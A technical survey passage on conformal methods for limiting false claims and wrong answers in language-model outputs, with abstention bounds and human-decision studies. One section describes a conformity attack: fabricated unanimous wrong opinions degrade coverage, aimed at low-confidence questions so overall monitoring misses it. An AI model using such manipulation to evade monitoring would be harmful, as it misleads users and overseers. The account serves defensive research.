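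Prinster and colleagues tested this on the MedLFQA answers that Cherian and colleagues had prepared. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the answers, GPT-4o had split them into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. A claim counts as false here if GPT-3.5-Turbo found no support for it, so grading mistakes affect the guarantee. In each run, Prinster and colleagues used 70% of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing, with 200 possible thresholds. They tried 20 targets for the share of false claims, from 0.5% to 10%, and averaged over 25 random splits.

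The average share of false claims stayed at or below every target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more. The alternatives were conformal risk control with the worst loss for each answer, and Learn then Test. The comparison with Learn then Test is somewhat unequal, because Learn then Test also protects against an unlucky calibration set.

The experiment supports the method more strongly than the theorem does. The theorem limits the average loss to α + Kε, where K is the fastest rate at which the loss on any answer can change with the threshold, and ε measures how far the threshold moves when one calibration question replaces another. The false share of a single answer jumps as the threshold changes, so no finite K exists and the theorem doesn't cover this loss directly.

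Limiting the average share of false claims to 10% is a much weaker guarantee than a 90% chance that an answer contains no false claims. If every answer kept ten claims and one of them was false, the average share would be 10%, but every answer would contain a false claim. The stronger guarantee implies the weaker one, because the share is zero in answers with no false claims and at most 100% in the rest.

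### When the remaining claims don't fit together

All these filters judge each claim separately and then delete some. This does little harm in a biography, where a birthplace still makes sense without a date of death, but it can do more in an argument, where a step may rely on earlier ones that were deleted.

An answer can still be useful after some of its claims are deleted. Mohri and Hashimoto show a problem that asks for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 wrongly took the middle term to be i instead of −i and got 3i. The filter removed the wrong step and the wrong total. It kept the other two terms, which were correct, and left the reader to work out the middle one.

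*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a worse result. A model had to find two unknown coordinates of points on a line. It wrote two expressions for the slope and set them equal. The filter removed some false steps at the end, but it also removed the second expression. Every remaining claim was true, but a reader couldn't follow the argument because it equated two slopes after giving only one.

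Rubin-Toles and colleagues set a stricter standard than the truth of each claim. They call an answer coherently factual if each claim follows from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph with arrows from each claim to the claims that rely on it. The method considers only sets of claims that include everything their members rely on, and calibrates a threshold to choose among them. If the filter removes a step, it also removes whatever depends on that step, even if it happens to be true. An unnecessary arrow only makes the filter remove more than it needs to, but a missing arrow can leave a step without support. GPT-4o isn't guaranteed to draw every arrow that is needed, though Rubin-Toles and colleagues report that its graphs were good enough in practice.

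On mathematics problems from MATH and a second collection, FELM, answers filtered to meet the stricter requirement kept at least 80% of their claims at a 90% guarantee of coherent factuality. They were about as complete as answers whose claims were filtered separately.

The graph method can remove a much larger share of the claims on other questions. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied it to a collection of question-answering tasks. It kept an average of 17% of the claims and removed every claim from a substantial fraction of the answers. The two results come from different questions, and removing a single doubtful claim near the start of an argument can also remove everything after it.

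### Stopping before the first doubtful step

Wang and colleagues calibrate a rule for when the model should stop writing, so that nothing needs deleting afterwards. The model adds one claim at a time, and each claim comes after the claims it relies on. A trained classifier estimates how risky the text has become, and generation stops when this estimate crosses a threshold. The method then returns the text as it stood before the last claim was added.

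For this to work, the score must never fall as the text grows. Otherwise the model might stop at a step that looks risky even though a longer version would have passed. A classifier's output can go up or down, so Wang and colleagues add a penalty λ for every claim:

score = estimated risk + λ × number of claims.

If λ is large enough, the score can only rise. But the larger λ is, the more the rule resembles a plain limit on length. The smallest λ that works for all questions is too hard to compute, so λ is chosen based on how much the estimated risk fluctuates on the calibration questions.

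The text before the stopping point is coherent, because it contains everything each step relies on, but the reader gets only the beginning of an argument. A filter could remove one doubtful claim and keep later ones that don't depend on it, whereas a model that stops never writes those later claims. Wang and colleagues still found that these unfinished arguments were a better starting point for further reasoning than filtered ones, with accuracy 18.77% higher on average.

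They also offer a second target for users who find that limiting false claims leaves too little text. The model keeps adding text until, with probability 1 − α, the text includes every true claim. This is an outer set, and it can include false claims.

### Choosing a whole answer instead of editing one

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object that any filter can only take text away. If the model's first answer was poor, the filtered one will be short or unhelpful, even when the model could have written a better answer on another attempt. Their method leaves each answer intact and changes which answer the reader gets:

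1. Sample 20 answers to the question.
2. Score each claim by how likely it is to be true if the claims before it are true, and multiply the scores within each answer.
3. Discard the answers whose product is below a threshold τ.
4. Return one of the remaining answers at random, or decline to answer.

The name posterior sampling comes from probability theory. The model's usual distribution over answers is the prior, and restricting it to answers that pass the threshold gives the posterior. Declining is always possible because it starts with a fixed weight β, which was 0.1 in the experiments, while the 20 samples share the other 0.9. If m of the 20 pass, the chance of declining is

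β / (β + (1 − β) × m/20).

| Answers that pass, out of 20 | Chance of declining |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 0 | 100% |

Graders check all 20 answers to every calibration question, which shows how likely the procedure is, at each threshold, to return an answer with a false claim. That probability can rise when a stricter threshold discards a good answer, so the method uses the highest value at the current or any stricter threshold. It then applies the usual rule of conformal risk control, which keeps the probability that the returned answer contains a false claim at or below α. A refusal counts as free of errors.

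Emmenegger and colleagues compared posterior sampling with conformal factuality on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems, averaging results over ten random splits. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 decided which were true. Both methods met their targets. In mathematics, conformal factuality's filtering left a very high proportion of solutions incomplete once the target for error-free answers reached 60%. This was less of a problem with posterior sampling. Among the solutions it returned, the share that reached the correct final answer grew as the target became stricter.

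Filtering removes some claims from nearly every answer, while posterior sampling returns full answers to easy questions and declines many hard ones. The answers that posterior sampling returned therefore contained substantially more claims than filtered answers, but on biographies they were slightly less likely to be completely true. Refusals, like empty sets under an FDR limit, don't count as errors, so the remaining answers can contain more errors within the same limit.

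GPT-5.4 also rated the biographies for completeness, fluency and helpfulness. It gave posterior sampling higher ratings when refusals, in which the model replied that it didn't know the person, were excluded. When they were included, heavily edited biographies scored higher on average than a mixture of full biographies and refusals. The filtered texts may have been harder to read because they had not gone through the rewriting step that Mohri and Hashimoto used, and no human readers rated the biographies.

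## Withholding answers: the least abstention a target requires, and what happens when data change

Many systems have to return one answer or none. A hospital program can pass a generated X-ray report to a doctor or leave the image for a radiologist, and a chatbot can answer a question or reply "I don't know". Researchers call this selective prediction. The prediction set has at most one member, and an empty set is an abstention.

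When a system releases at most one answer per question, the number and the share of wrong answers in a set are the same. Both are 1 if the answer is wrong, and 0 if it is right or withheld. An abstention counts as zero errors, so a system that answers only one question in five can meet a 10% limit on either measure even if half its released answers are wrong. People who see only the released answers care more about the error rate among those answers, which depends on many questions together.

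In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) give methods for both quantities. The marginal deployment risk is the average loss per question, counting each abstention as zero loss. The selective deployment risk is the average loss per released output in a batch. They recommend the marginal risk for users with a fixed budget for errors, and the selective risk for users who want to release only low-risk outputs. Their methods also handle losses other than right or wrong, such as the money a laboratory wastes on an inactive compound.

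If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, limiting the marginal risk means limiting the average number of wrong answers per question. Ordinary conformal risk control can do this, with B = 1. With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 0.1, the threshold can be set so that up to 99 of those questions get wrong answers. Limiting the error rate among released answers requires a different method.

### Choosing which answers to release

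Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, limit the share of wrong outputs among those released from a batch. By "aligned" they mean only that an output meets a stated criterion, such as agreeing with an expert's report. The method has four steps:

1. Let the model answer n calibration questions, and grade each output as right or wrong.
2. Using other labelled questions, train a predictor to estimate how likely an output is to be right. Score all calibration outputs and all m new outputs with it.
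3. Give each new output a p-value, which is one plus the number of wrong calibration outputs that score at least as high, divided by n + 1.
4. Sort the p-values and find the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most αr/m. Release the r outputs with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no r qualifies.

The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control the FDR in multiple testing. If the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, then

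E[ wrong outputs released / max(outputs released, 1) ] ≤ α.

This is an FDR across many questions, whereas the FDR of a prediction set averages the share of wrong answers within each question's list.

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions, ten new outputs and a target of 20%. The four smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07, and the rest are above 0.2. The fourth is below its cutoff of 0.2 × 4/10 = 0.08, so the method releases four outputs. The p-value of 0.07 means that six wrong calibration outputs scored at least as high as the fourth output. About 7% of questions should therefore produce a wrong output that scores this well, which is 0.7 expected among the ten new outputs. Dividing 0.7 by the four released outputs gives 17.5%, which is within the target.

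The cutoff depends on the whole batch, so the method may release an answer in a batch with many strong answers but withhold the same answer in a weaker batch. For a batch of one, the FDR is the probability of releasing a wrong answer, so the guarantee again limits the average number of wrong answers.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with two older models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. About half of OPT's answers and a quarter of LLaMA's were wrong. At a 5% target, the method released about half of LLaMA's right answers but almost none of OPT's. The average error rate stayed within the target in 500 repeated experiments, and a few hundred labelled questions were enough for good results. A simpler rule released an answer if the model gave it a probability of at least 1 − α of being true. Its error rate exceeded the target, and it released fewer right answers.

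In a second experiment, on X-ray reports, a report counted as right if at least 12 of its 14 labels matched those of a radiologist's report, so a released report could disagree with the radiologist on two findings without counting as an error.

### A guarantee that no rule can give

In the FDR, a batch with no released outputs counts as free of errors. Some researchers instead want to limit the error rate given that the system releases an answer, which is P(released and wrong) divided by P(released). No useful rule can guarantee such a limit for all data.

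Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and its scores are pure noise. Then half of the answers a system releases will be wrong on average, whichever ones it chooses. To keep the conditional error rate at 10%, the system must withhold every answer, whatever the calibration data look like.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has a language model judge which of two responses is better, and accepts the judgment only if the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the method keeps a running total over the accepted judgments in the calibration set, subtracting α for each right one and adding 1 − α for each wrong one. It picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or less, and accepts nothing if there is none. The paper's theorem states that the error rate among accepted judgments is at most α for any exchangeable data. But suppose the uncertainty scores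 are pure noise, half the judgments are wrong, and α = 0.1. The total then reaches −1 if the ten most confident judgments are all right. With a large calibration set, it reaches −1 at some threshold in about one calibration set in 1,000. The method accepts judgments only in those cases, and half of the judgments it accepts are wrong, which is well above the 10% limit.

The proof again assumes a monotone loss, but this loss is not monotone. As the threshold loosens, an extra right answer lowers the total loss and an extra wrong one raises it. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use the same loss and recognise the problem, so they claim control only in the limit of a large calibration set, and only under extra conditions.

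Both methods worked well on real data, where scores carry some information. Badshah and colleagues ask the judge twice, with the two responses in opposite orders, and average the results to cancel any preference for whichever comes first. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% target, the error rate among accepted judgments was 9.7% to 9.9%. Lin and Dong set a 15% target. Their method answered 46.2% of questions about a passage of text, with 14.3% of those answers wrong, and 58.7% of medical exam questions, with 13.8% wrong. The share answered by a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality was six to seven percentage points lower.

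A user who needs a proven guarantee for small samples can control the FDR or accept a small probability δ that the calibration set is misleading, as in Learn then Test. Both options handle the noisy example correctly because they allow rare accidental releases.

Some users would rather see the candidates before choosing a target. A laboratory with 50 free test slots may want to fill them all and know roughly how many tests will fail. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) offers a series of possible selections, each with an estimate of its share of errors. The user may pick any of them after seeing the data. The guarantee is that the true share divided by the estimate is at most 1 on average. The average share of errors can still exceed the average estimate. For example, suppose the estimate is 10% when no selected item is wrong and 50% when all are wrong, and both cases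 are equally likely. The average ratio is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, but the average share of errors is 50% while the average estimate is 30%.

### The least abstention a target requires

Even the best of these methods must withhold many answers if the model is often wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum they must withhold. Let μ be the average loss when the system releases every output, with each loss between 0 and 1. Let α < μ be the target for released outputs, and let p be the share of outputs released.

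The released outputs contribute at most αp to the average loss, because they meet the target. The withheld outputs contribute at most 1 − p, even if every one of them is completely wrong. Together they make up the whole average, so

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

Solving for the share withheld gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Suppose 24 of every 100 outputs are wrong and the target is 10%. The formula gives 0.14/0.9, or 15.6%. If the system withholds 15.6 outputs per 100, all of them wrong, it releases 84.4, of which 8.4 are wrong, just within the target. Withholding a right output would make the target harder to meet.

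Kotte measured μ for six open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. The tasks were extracting names from text, answering short questions, answering multiple-choice questions and filling in the fields of a structured record. For names, the loss is one minus the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted names that are correct with the share of real names found, so both missed and wrong names add to the loss. On news articles, the largest model had an average loss of 0.24, so at a 10% target it must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs. The smallest had an average loss of 0.42 and must withhold at least 35.6%.

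The table gives the average loss of the five smaller models on each dataset, and the minimum abstention that follows from it:

| Dataset | Average loss | Minimum abstention, 10% target | Minimum abstention, 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news articles | 0.356 | 28.4% | 19.5% |
| Names in Wikipedia | 0.540 | 48.9% | 42.5% |
| Names in social media posts | 0.480 | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.441 | 37.9% | 30.1% |
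| Google search questions | 0.804 | 78.2% | 75.5% |
| Science and mathematics exams | 0.516 | 46.2% | 39.5% |
| Humanities exams | 0.333 | 25.9% | 16.6% |
| Structured records | 0.033 | 0% | 0% |

These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which would have lower floors on the same data, but the formula applies to any model.

The same reasoning gives the minimum abstention for a limit k on the average number of wrong answers. A system that gives one answer to every question averages μ wrong answers, where μ is now the share of answers that are wrong. Each abstention removes at most one wrong answer, so the system must withhold at least a share μ − k of its answers. If k is 1 or more, the system doesn't need to abstain, because a single answer counts as at most one wrong answer.

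### Why so few thresholds passed

A user must also be able to find a threshold that meets the target and certify it on calibration data. Kotte tried this for 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. Each trial used 60% of the data for calibration and a δ of 0.1.

Kotte compared three tests. The first uses Hoeffding's inequality. The second uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which allows a smaller margin when the losses vary little. The third works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, for each calibration output that a threshold would release, multiplies the stake by 1 + κ(α − loss), where κ is between 0 and 0.5 and depends only on earlier outputs. If the true average loss is α or more, no bet has a positive expected gain, so the stake reaches 10 with probability at most 1/10. A threshold passes if the stake ends at 10 or more.

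| Task | Combinations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting names | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Short questions | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple choice | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Structured records | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Total | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

None of the certified thresholds exceeded its target on the test data. Almost all of these thresholds came from the structured records, where the models made few mistakes.

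The abstention floor can't be the whole explanation for the failures elsewhere, although Kotte attributes them to it. On news articles, a minimum abstention of 15.6% would still let the largest model release up to 84.4% of its outputs, yet no threshold passed at 10%.

Part of the cause is the search procedure, fixed sequence testing, which starts with the strictest threshold that releases at least 20 calibration outputs. In the form Kotte uses, Hoeffding's inequality needs 150 released outputs to certify a 10% target, even if none contains a mistake. If the strictest threshold releases only a few dozen outputs, it therefore fails automatically, and the search ends there. The betting test needs at least 49 outputs without a mistake. On the structured records, Hoeffding's inequality could not certify a 5% target with 360 calibration examples, however good the model was.

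The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value from Learn then Test does better because it can certify a threshold with only 22 outputs, if none is wrong. In Kotte's data it certified 94 combinations. Over five random splits, 6 of its 479 certified thresholds (1.3%) exceeded the target on test data, well below the permitted 10%. Kotte prefers the other tests because their certified thresholds almost never exceeded the target, but a user who has accepted δ = 0.1 gains nothing from that caution. Starting the search at a threshold that releases a few hundred outputs would probably also help.

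### What better scores can change

To reach the floor, a system must withhold only completely wrong outputs, so its score must rank every wrong output below every right one. With a useless score, the error rate among released outputs is μ at every threshold, and the system must withhold everything. Better scores reduce abstention towards the floor, but never below it.

A method can withhold far more answers than the target requires. In the trivia experiment of Gui and colleagues, about a quarter of LLaMA's answers were wrong, so a 5% target requires withholding at least about 21% of all answers. Releasing only half of the right answers means withholding roughly 60%.

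Partial mistakes also raise the minimum. Suppose μ = 0.5 and α = 0.25, so the floor is one third. If half the outputs are perfect and half are completely wrong, a perfect score reaches this floor. If the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect score still requires withholding half of the outputs, because too few are completely wrong. No score can remove this increase, which depends only on how the model's mistakes are distributed.

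Kotte's scores could have been much better. For the largest model, Kotte used only two, both based on the probabilities of the generated tokens. On news articles, averaged across models, each of these scores ranked a better output above a worse one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score based on how often ten samples gave the same output was right 71% of the time on news articles and up to 82% on trivia questions, but Kotte did not compute it for the largest model.

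Combining the scores helped little. It improved the ranking in 23 of 34 cases, but the average gain was less than half a percentage point, and it certified nothing that a single score had not already certified. The test was a hard one for the combination, because Kotte had to use half of the calibration data to fit it. The floor falls only if the model makes fewer mistakes or the user accepts a looser target. At a target of 40%, the best test certified 28% of the combinations for extracting names, 13% for short questions and 19% for multiple choice.

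### When the new questions are harder

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Kotte tested what happens when they don't by applying thresholds chosen on news articles to social media or Wikipedia, and thresholds chosen on trivia to Google search questions. The error rate among released outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 runs. In the other two, the system released almost nothing.

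The new data were much harder, with average losses between 0.40 and 0.84, so meeting the target would have required withholding at least a third of the outputs. However, these thresholds probably had no valid guarantee even before the data changed. In Kotte's main results, none of the three tests certified a 10% target for extracting names or answering short questions on the original data. The runs show that a threshold tuned on easy data does badly on hard data, but they are weaker evidence about how certified thresholds fail.

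Kotte tried two remedies. One was online adjustment, a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, which changes the threshold after every question. The system should become stricter after releasing a wrong answer and slightly looser after anything else. This also missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, at all seven step sizes that Kotte tried. But the update formula in the paper has the wrong sign, so it lowers the required score after an error and the system releases more. The results are consistent with this mistake, because in half of the runs the system still released at least 90% of its outputs, although their average loss was between 0.43 and 0.73. The experiment therefore doesn't show that online adjustment fails.

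With the correct sign, online adjustment has a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. Let scores lie between 0 and 1, and let the system release an answer if its score is at least λ. After each question, add γ(e − α) to λ, where e is 1 if the system released a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Once λ exceeds 1, the system releases nothing and λ falls, so λ can never rise above 1 + γ. The total of all the changes is therefore at most 1 + γ, which after T questions gives

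average number of wrong answers per question ≤ α + (1 + γ)/(γT).

With γ = 0.01, α = 0.1 and 10,000 questions, the bound is about 0.11. The system only needs feedback, soon after it releases each answer, on whether that answer was wrong.

This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of released answers. The limit also applies to a long-run average, so users may receive many wrong answers just after the data change.

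Kotte's other remedy is a monitor that tracks, for each possible threshold, the average loss of all past outputs that scored above it. The monitor adds a margin for chance, valid at every moment, to each average to get an upper bound on the loss. It releases an output only if the output passes a threshold whose upper bound is within the target. The monitor needs the true result for every output, including the withheld ones, so it requires a reliable automatic checker or people who review every answer.

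The monitor met the target in all 16 runs only because it released nothing. Where the target was attainable, it released 65% of one model's structured records at a 10% target, with no errors among them, and 97% of the same model's outputs on news articles at a 40% target, with an average loss of 0.26.

Kotte also proves that a system which gets feedback only on the answers it releases can't guarantee a running error rate below the target for every possible change in the data, unless it releases nothing. An adversary can make the first released answer wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%. Full feedback, which Kotte concludes is the solution, doesn't prevent this, because past results don't reveal whether the next answer will be right. The monitor's theorem covers the average risk of past outputs, and it helps when data change slowly enough for recent risk to indicate future risk.

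### When other opinions change the scores

A model's scores can also change while the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four small language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then gave the models the same kind of questions but added an invented conversation in which the other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%. When the participants disagreed or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

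Results for some questions were worse than the average. Hu and Su combined the four models' probabilities into one prediction and looked at questions on which the combined model had little confidence in the right answer but its prediction set still usually included that answer. Coverage on these questions fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could exploit this without knowing the right answers, by targeting the 10% of questions on which the model was least confident. This could cut coverage on those questions from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, so someone monitoring the overall figure might not notice.

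Standard corrections for changing data don't help much here. One gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, but the questions haven't changed, so all the weights are equal. Calibrating each model separately still left coverage at 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, while Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%.

Including the misleading conversations in the calibration data restored 90% coverage but enlarged the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. When the system released an answer only if the set had one member, it answered 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack. Recalibrating also requires labelled examples of the same kind of pressure, which a defender may not have before an attack. Hu and Su leave online adjustment to future work.

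They do offer a way to compare models in advance, by measuring how often misleading opinions make each model change its answer. Models that changed their answers more often generally lost more coverage. Coverage fell to 63% even for Qwen2.5-32B, the most confident model before the attack.

### How far this applies to limits on wrong answers

Hu and Su measured coverage, which doesn't give the number of wrong answers in a set, because a set can lose its right answer without gaining a wrong one. Their closest measurement is for the rule that releases only one-member sets. When the misleading conversation changed the combined model's first choice from right to wrong, the system released the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. The figure for Qwen2.5-32B was 71.4%.

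Like coverage, a limit on the number of wrong answers is vulnerable because its proof relies on exchangeability. If other opinions raise a wrong answer's probability, any set that contains it looks safer than it is and may pass the threshold. None of these studies measured how many wrong answers would enter longer lists in such an attack or after a move to a harder dataset.

The possible damage is easy to bound if only some of the questions change. Suppose a share ε of new questions comes from an unknown source and the rest still match the calibration questions. The average number of wrong answers is at most k on the familiar questions and at most B on the others, so overall it is at most

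(1 − ε)k + εB.

With k = 1, B = 100 and 5% unfamiliar questions, the bound is 5.95, nearly six times the limit. Shortening the list of candidates to B = 10 lowers the bound to 1.45. A (k, δ) limit is less affected by unfamiliar questions, because each question counts as at most one failure. With δ = 0.1 and the same 5%, the chance of exceeding k rises to at most 14.5%, whatever the length of the list.

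## What an answer set tells the person who reads it

Even when a guarantee holds, a reader has to know which kind it is, because a model's doubt lengthens the list under one guarantee and shortens it under another. Suppose a weak model answers two questions that have five right answers each. The easy one is "Which countries border Switzerland?" The model gives Germany, France, Italy, Austria and Liechtenstein probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92, and its next candidate, Luxembourg, only 0.05. The hard one is "Which countries border Uganda?":

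| Candidate | Probability | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 0.60 | yes |
| Tanzania | 0.55 | yes |
| Rwanda | 0.50 | yes |
| Burundi | 0.45 | no |
| DR Congo | 0.40 | yes |
| South Sudan | 0.35 | yes |
| Ethiopia | 0.30 | no |
| Somalia | 0.15 | no |

If the aim is to cover all the right answers, calibration might set the cutoff at a probability of 0.30. The list for Switzerland then has five countries, all correct. The list for Uganda has seven, including Burundi and Ethiopia, which are wrong.

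With a limit on the number of wrong answers, using the sum score and a threshold of 1, the set for Switzerland contains the same five countries. The set for Uganda contains only Kenya and Tanzania, because adding Rwanda would raise the score from 0.85 to 1.35. At a stricter threshold of 0.4, the Swiss set stays the same and the Ugandan set is empty.

However, a short list doesn't always mean that the model was unsure. Portugal borders only Spain, so a list of one country can be complete. A reader who doesn't know how many right answers there are can't tell this case from the Ugandan one. Similarly, an empty list may mean that the question has no right answer or that the model couldn't identify one reliably enough.

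If every question has exactly one right answer, a reader can learn more from the length of a list. A list of four answers then contains at least three wrong ones, whatever the guarantee. Since a list can hold at most one right answer, limiting the average number of wrong answers to k also limits the average length to k + 1.

### Putting the guarantees into words

These are statements that a system could truthfully show its readers:

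| Guarantee | Plain wording |
|---|---|
| 90% coverage | At least 90% of lists made this way contain a right answer. |
| Inner set, α = 0.1 | At least 90% of lists made this way contain no wrong answers. |
| k-FP validity, k = 1 | Lists made this way contain at most one wrong answer on average. |
| (k, δ)-FP validity, k = 1, δ = 0.1 | At least 90% of lists made this way contain at most one wrong answer. |
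| 10% FDR | On average, at most 10% of a list is wrong, counting an empty list as 0%. |

Each statement holds on average over calibration sets and assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions.

A single list may have many wrong answers even when the limit is "at most one wrong answer on average", which is easy to misread as a limit on each list. The average also doesn't give the chance that a particular answer is right. Someone with a list of five can't conclude that each answer is 80% likely to be correct, because the average also includes lists of other lengths. The (k, δ) limit is closer to what readers want to know, but its 90% is also an average over lists of every length.

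None of the limits on wrong answers guarantees a complete list, so a candidate may be missing only because the model's confidence in it was too low, as with Rwanda. If a list instead covers all the right answers 90% of the time, a missing candidate is probably wrong. However, an answer's inclusion is stronger support under a limit on wrong answers than on a coverage list. Inclusion on a coverage list is weak support because the list contains every candidate the model's scores don't rule out.

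Specialists also misread these guarantees. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found applied papers that describe ordinary coverage as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. They compare this to the common mistake of applying the 95% in a 95% confidence interval to the one interval at hand. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a paper on skin lesions, correctly calls the guarantee marginal but then describes an uncertainty bound "for each individual" as useful for personalised healthcare. Each patient gets a separate set, but the coverage rate is an average over patients.

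### Do people choose better with a set?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each participant did one of three tasks: recognising an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. One group had no help, one saw the model's top three answers, and one saw a conformal set. The sets had about the same coverage as the top-three lists, and the researchers told participants the coverage.

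The table gives the effect on accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Options | Average conformal set | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
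| Names | 10 | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The conformal sets contained fewer wrong answers than the top-three lists, and their length also indicated how sure the model was. The trial can't separate the effects of these two advantages, but the sets helped most when they had a single member. The sets didn't consistently save time. On two of the three tasks, people with a set were still less accurate than the model's first choice alone (59.1% against 67.2% for emotions).

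*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found more mixed results. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. Twelve of the photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, unlike anything in the calibration set. One group had no help. The others saw the model's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with their confidences, or a set with a 95% coverage target and no confidences.

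Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the set. The differences between displays were larger for particular kinds of photograph:

| Photographs | Average set size | Accuracy with top answer | With top ten | With set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, unaltered, smaller sets | 8.0 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Easy, altered | 16.6 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
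| Hard, altered, smaller sets | 30.1 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, altered, larger sets | 90.8 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The uncertainty ranges in the first row overlap. In the last row, people without help scored 52.2%, so a list of about 91 labels gave people no advantage. A single wrong answer could also do harm. In the third row, people who saw only the model's top answer did worse than people without help, who scored 23.6%.

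Wrong answers in a set can also make the right one harder to pick out. When people given a set mislabeled an unaltered photograph, the set contained the right label 60% of the time.

Harder photographs get larger sets, so these figures alone don't prove that larger sets cause mistakes. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives better evidence, because the researchers showed different people sets of different sizes for the same image. Their 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices about noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. Among images of similar difficulty, people were more accurate with smaller sets, except on the easiest images. This supports the assumption that removing wrong labels helps as long as the right one stays.

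### Following the list too closely

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants with conformal sets picked an answer from the set 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the task, which was close to the coverage they had been told. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared people who had to choose from the set with people who could pick "Other" and give a different label. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate over the whole range of useful coverage levels. Participants without help were right 76.0% of the time, and the model 84.8%.

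A person who must choose from an answer set will be wrong whenever it omits the right answer, even if they would have answered correctly alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, use conformal risk control to limit how often people are harmed in this way. Using data from two human studies, they found a trade-off between average accuracy and this kind of harm.

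Narrowed choices can also help with a series of decisions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Players who chose from a set of actions narrowed by an AI agent did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the agent alone. The researchers adjusted the amount of narrowing to improve results in the game.

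*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports experiments in which prediction sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups in the data than for others. Giving every group the same coverage widened the gap. Equal coverage generally requires longer sets for groups on which the model is weaker, and longer sets are harder to use.

None of these studies gave people lists with a limit on wrong answers, or lists of answers written by a language model. The results suggest that fewer wrong answers would help, but limiting their number also removes right answers. Since participants rarely looked outside a set, readers might miss those right answers unless the system warned them that the list could be incomplete. Forcing readers to choose from the list would be riskier than in the experiments above, because a limit on wrong answers doesn't limit how often the right answer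 is missing.

The effect also depends on how well readers can check answers. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes: an expert who always recognises the right answer if the set contains it, and a guesser who picks a member at random. Suppose a question has four options, with accurate probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Options shown, most probable first | Expert's accuracy | Guesser's accuracy |
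|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 70% | 35% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% |

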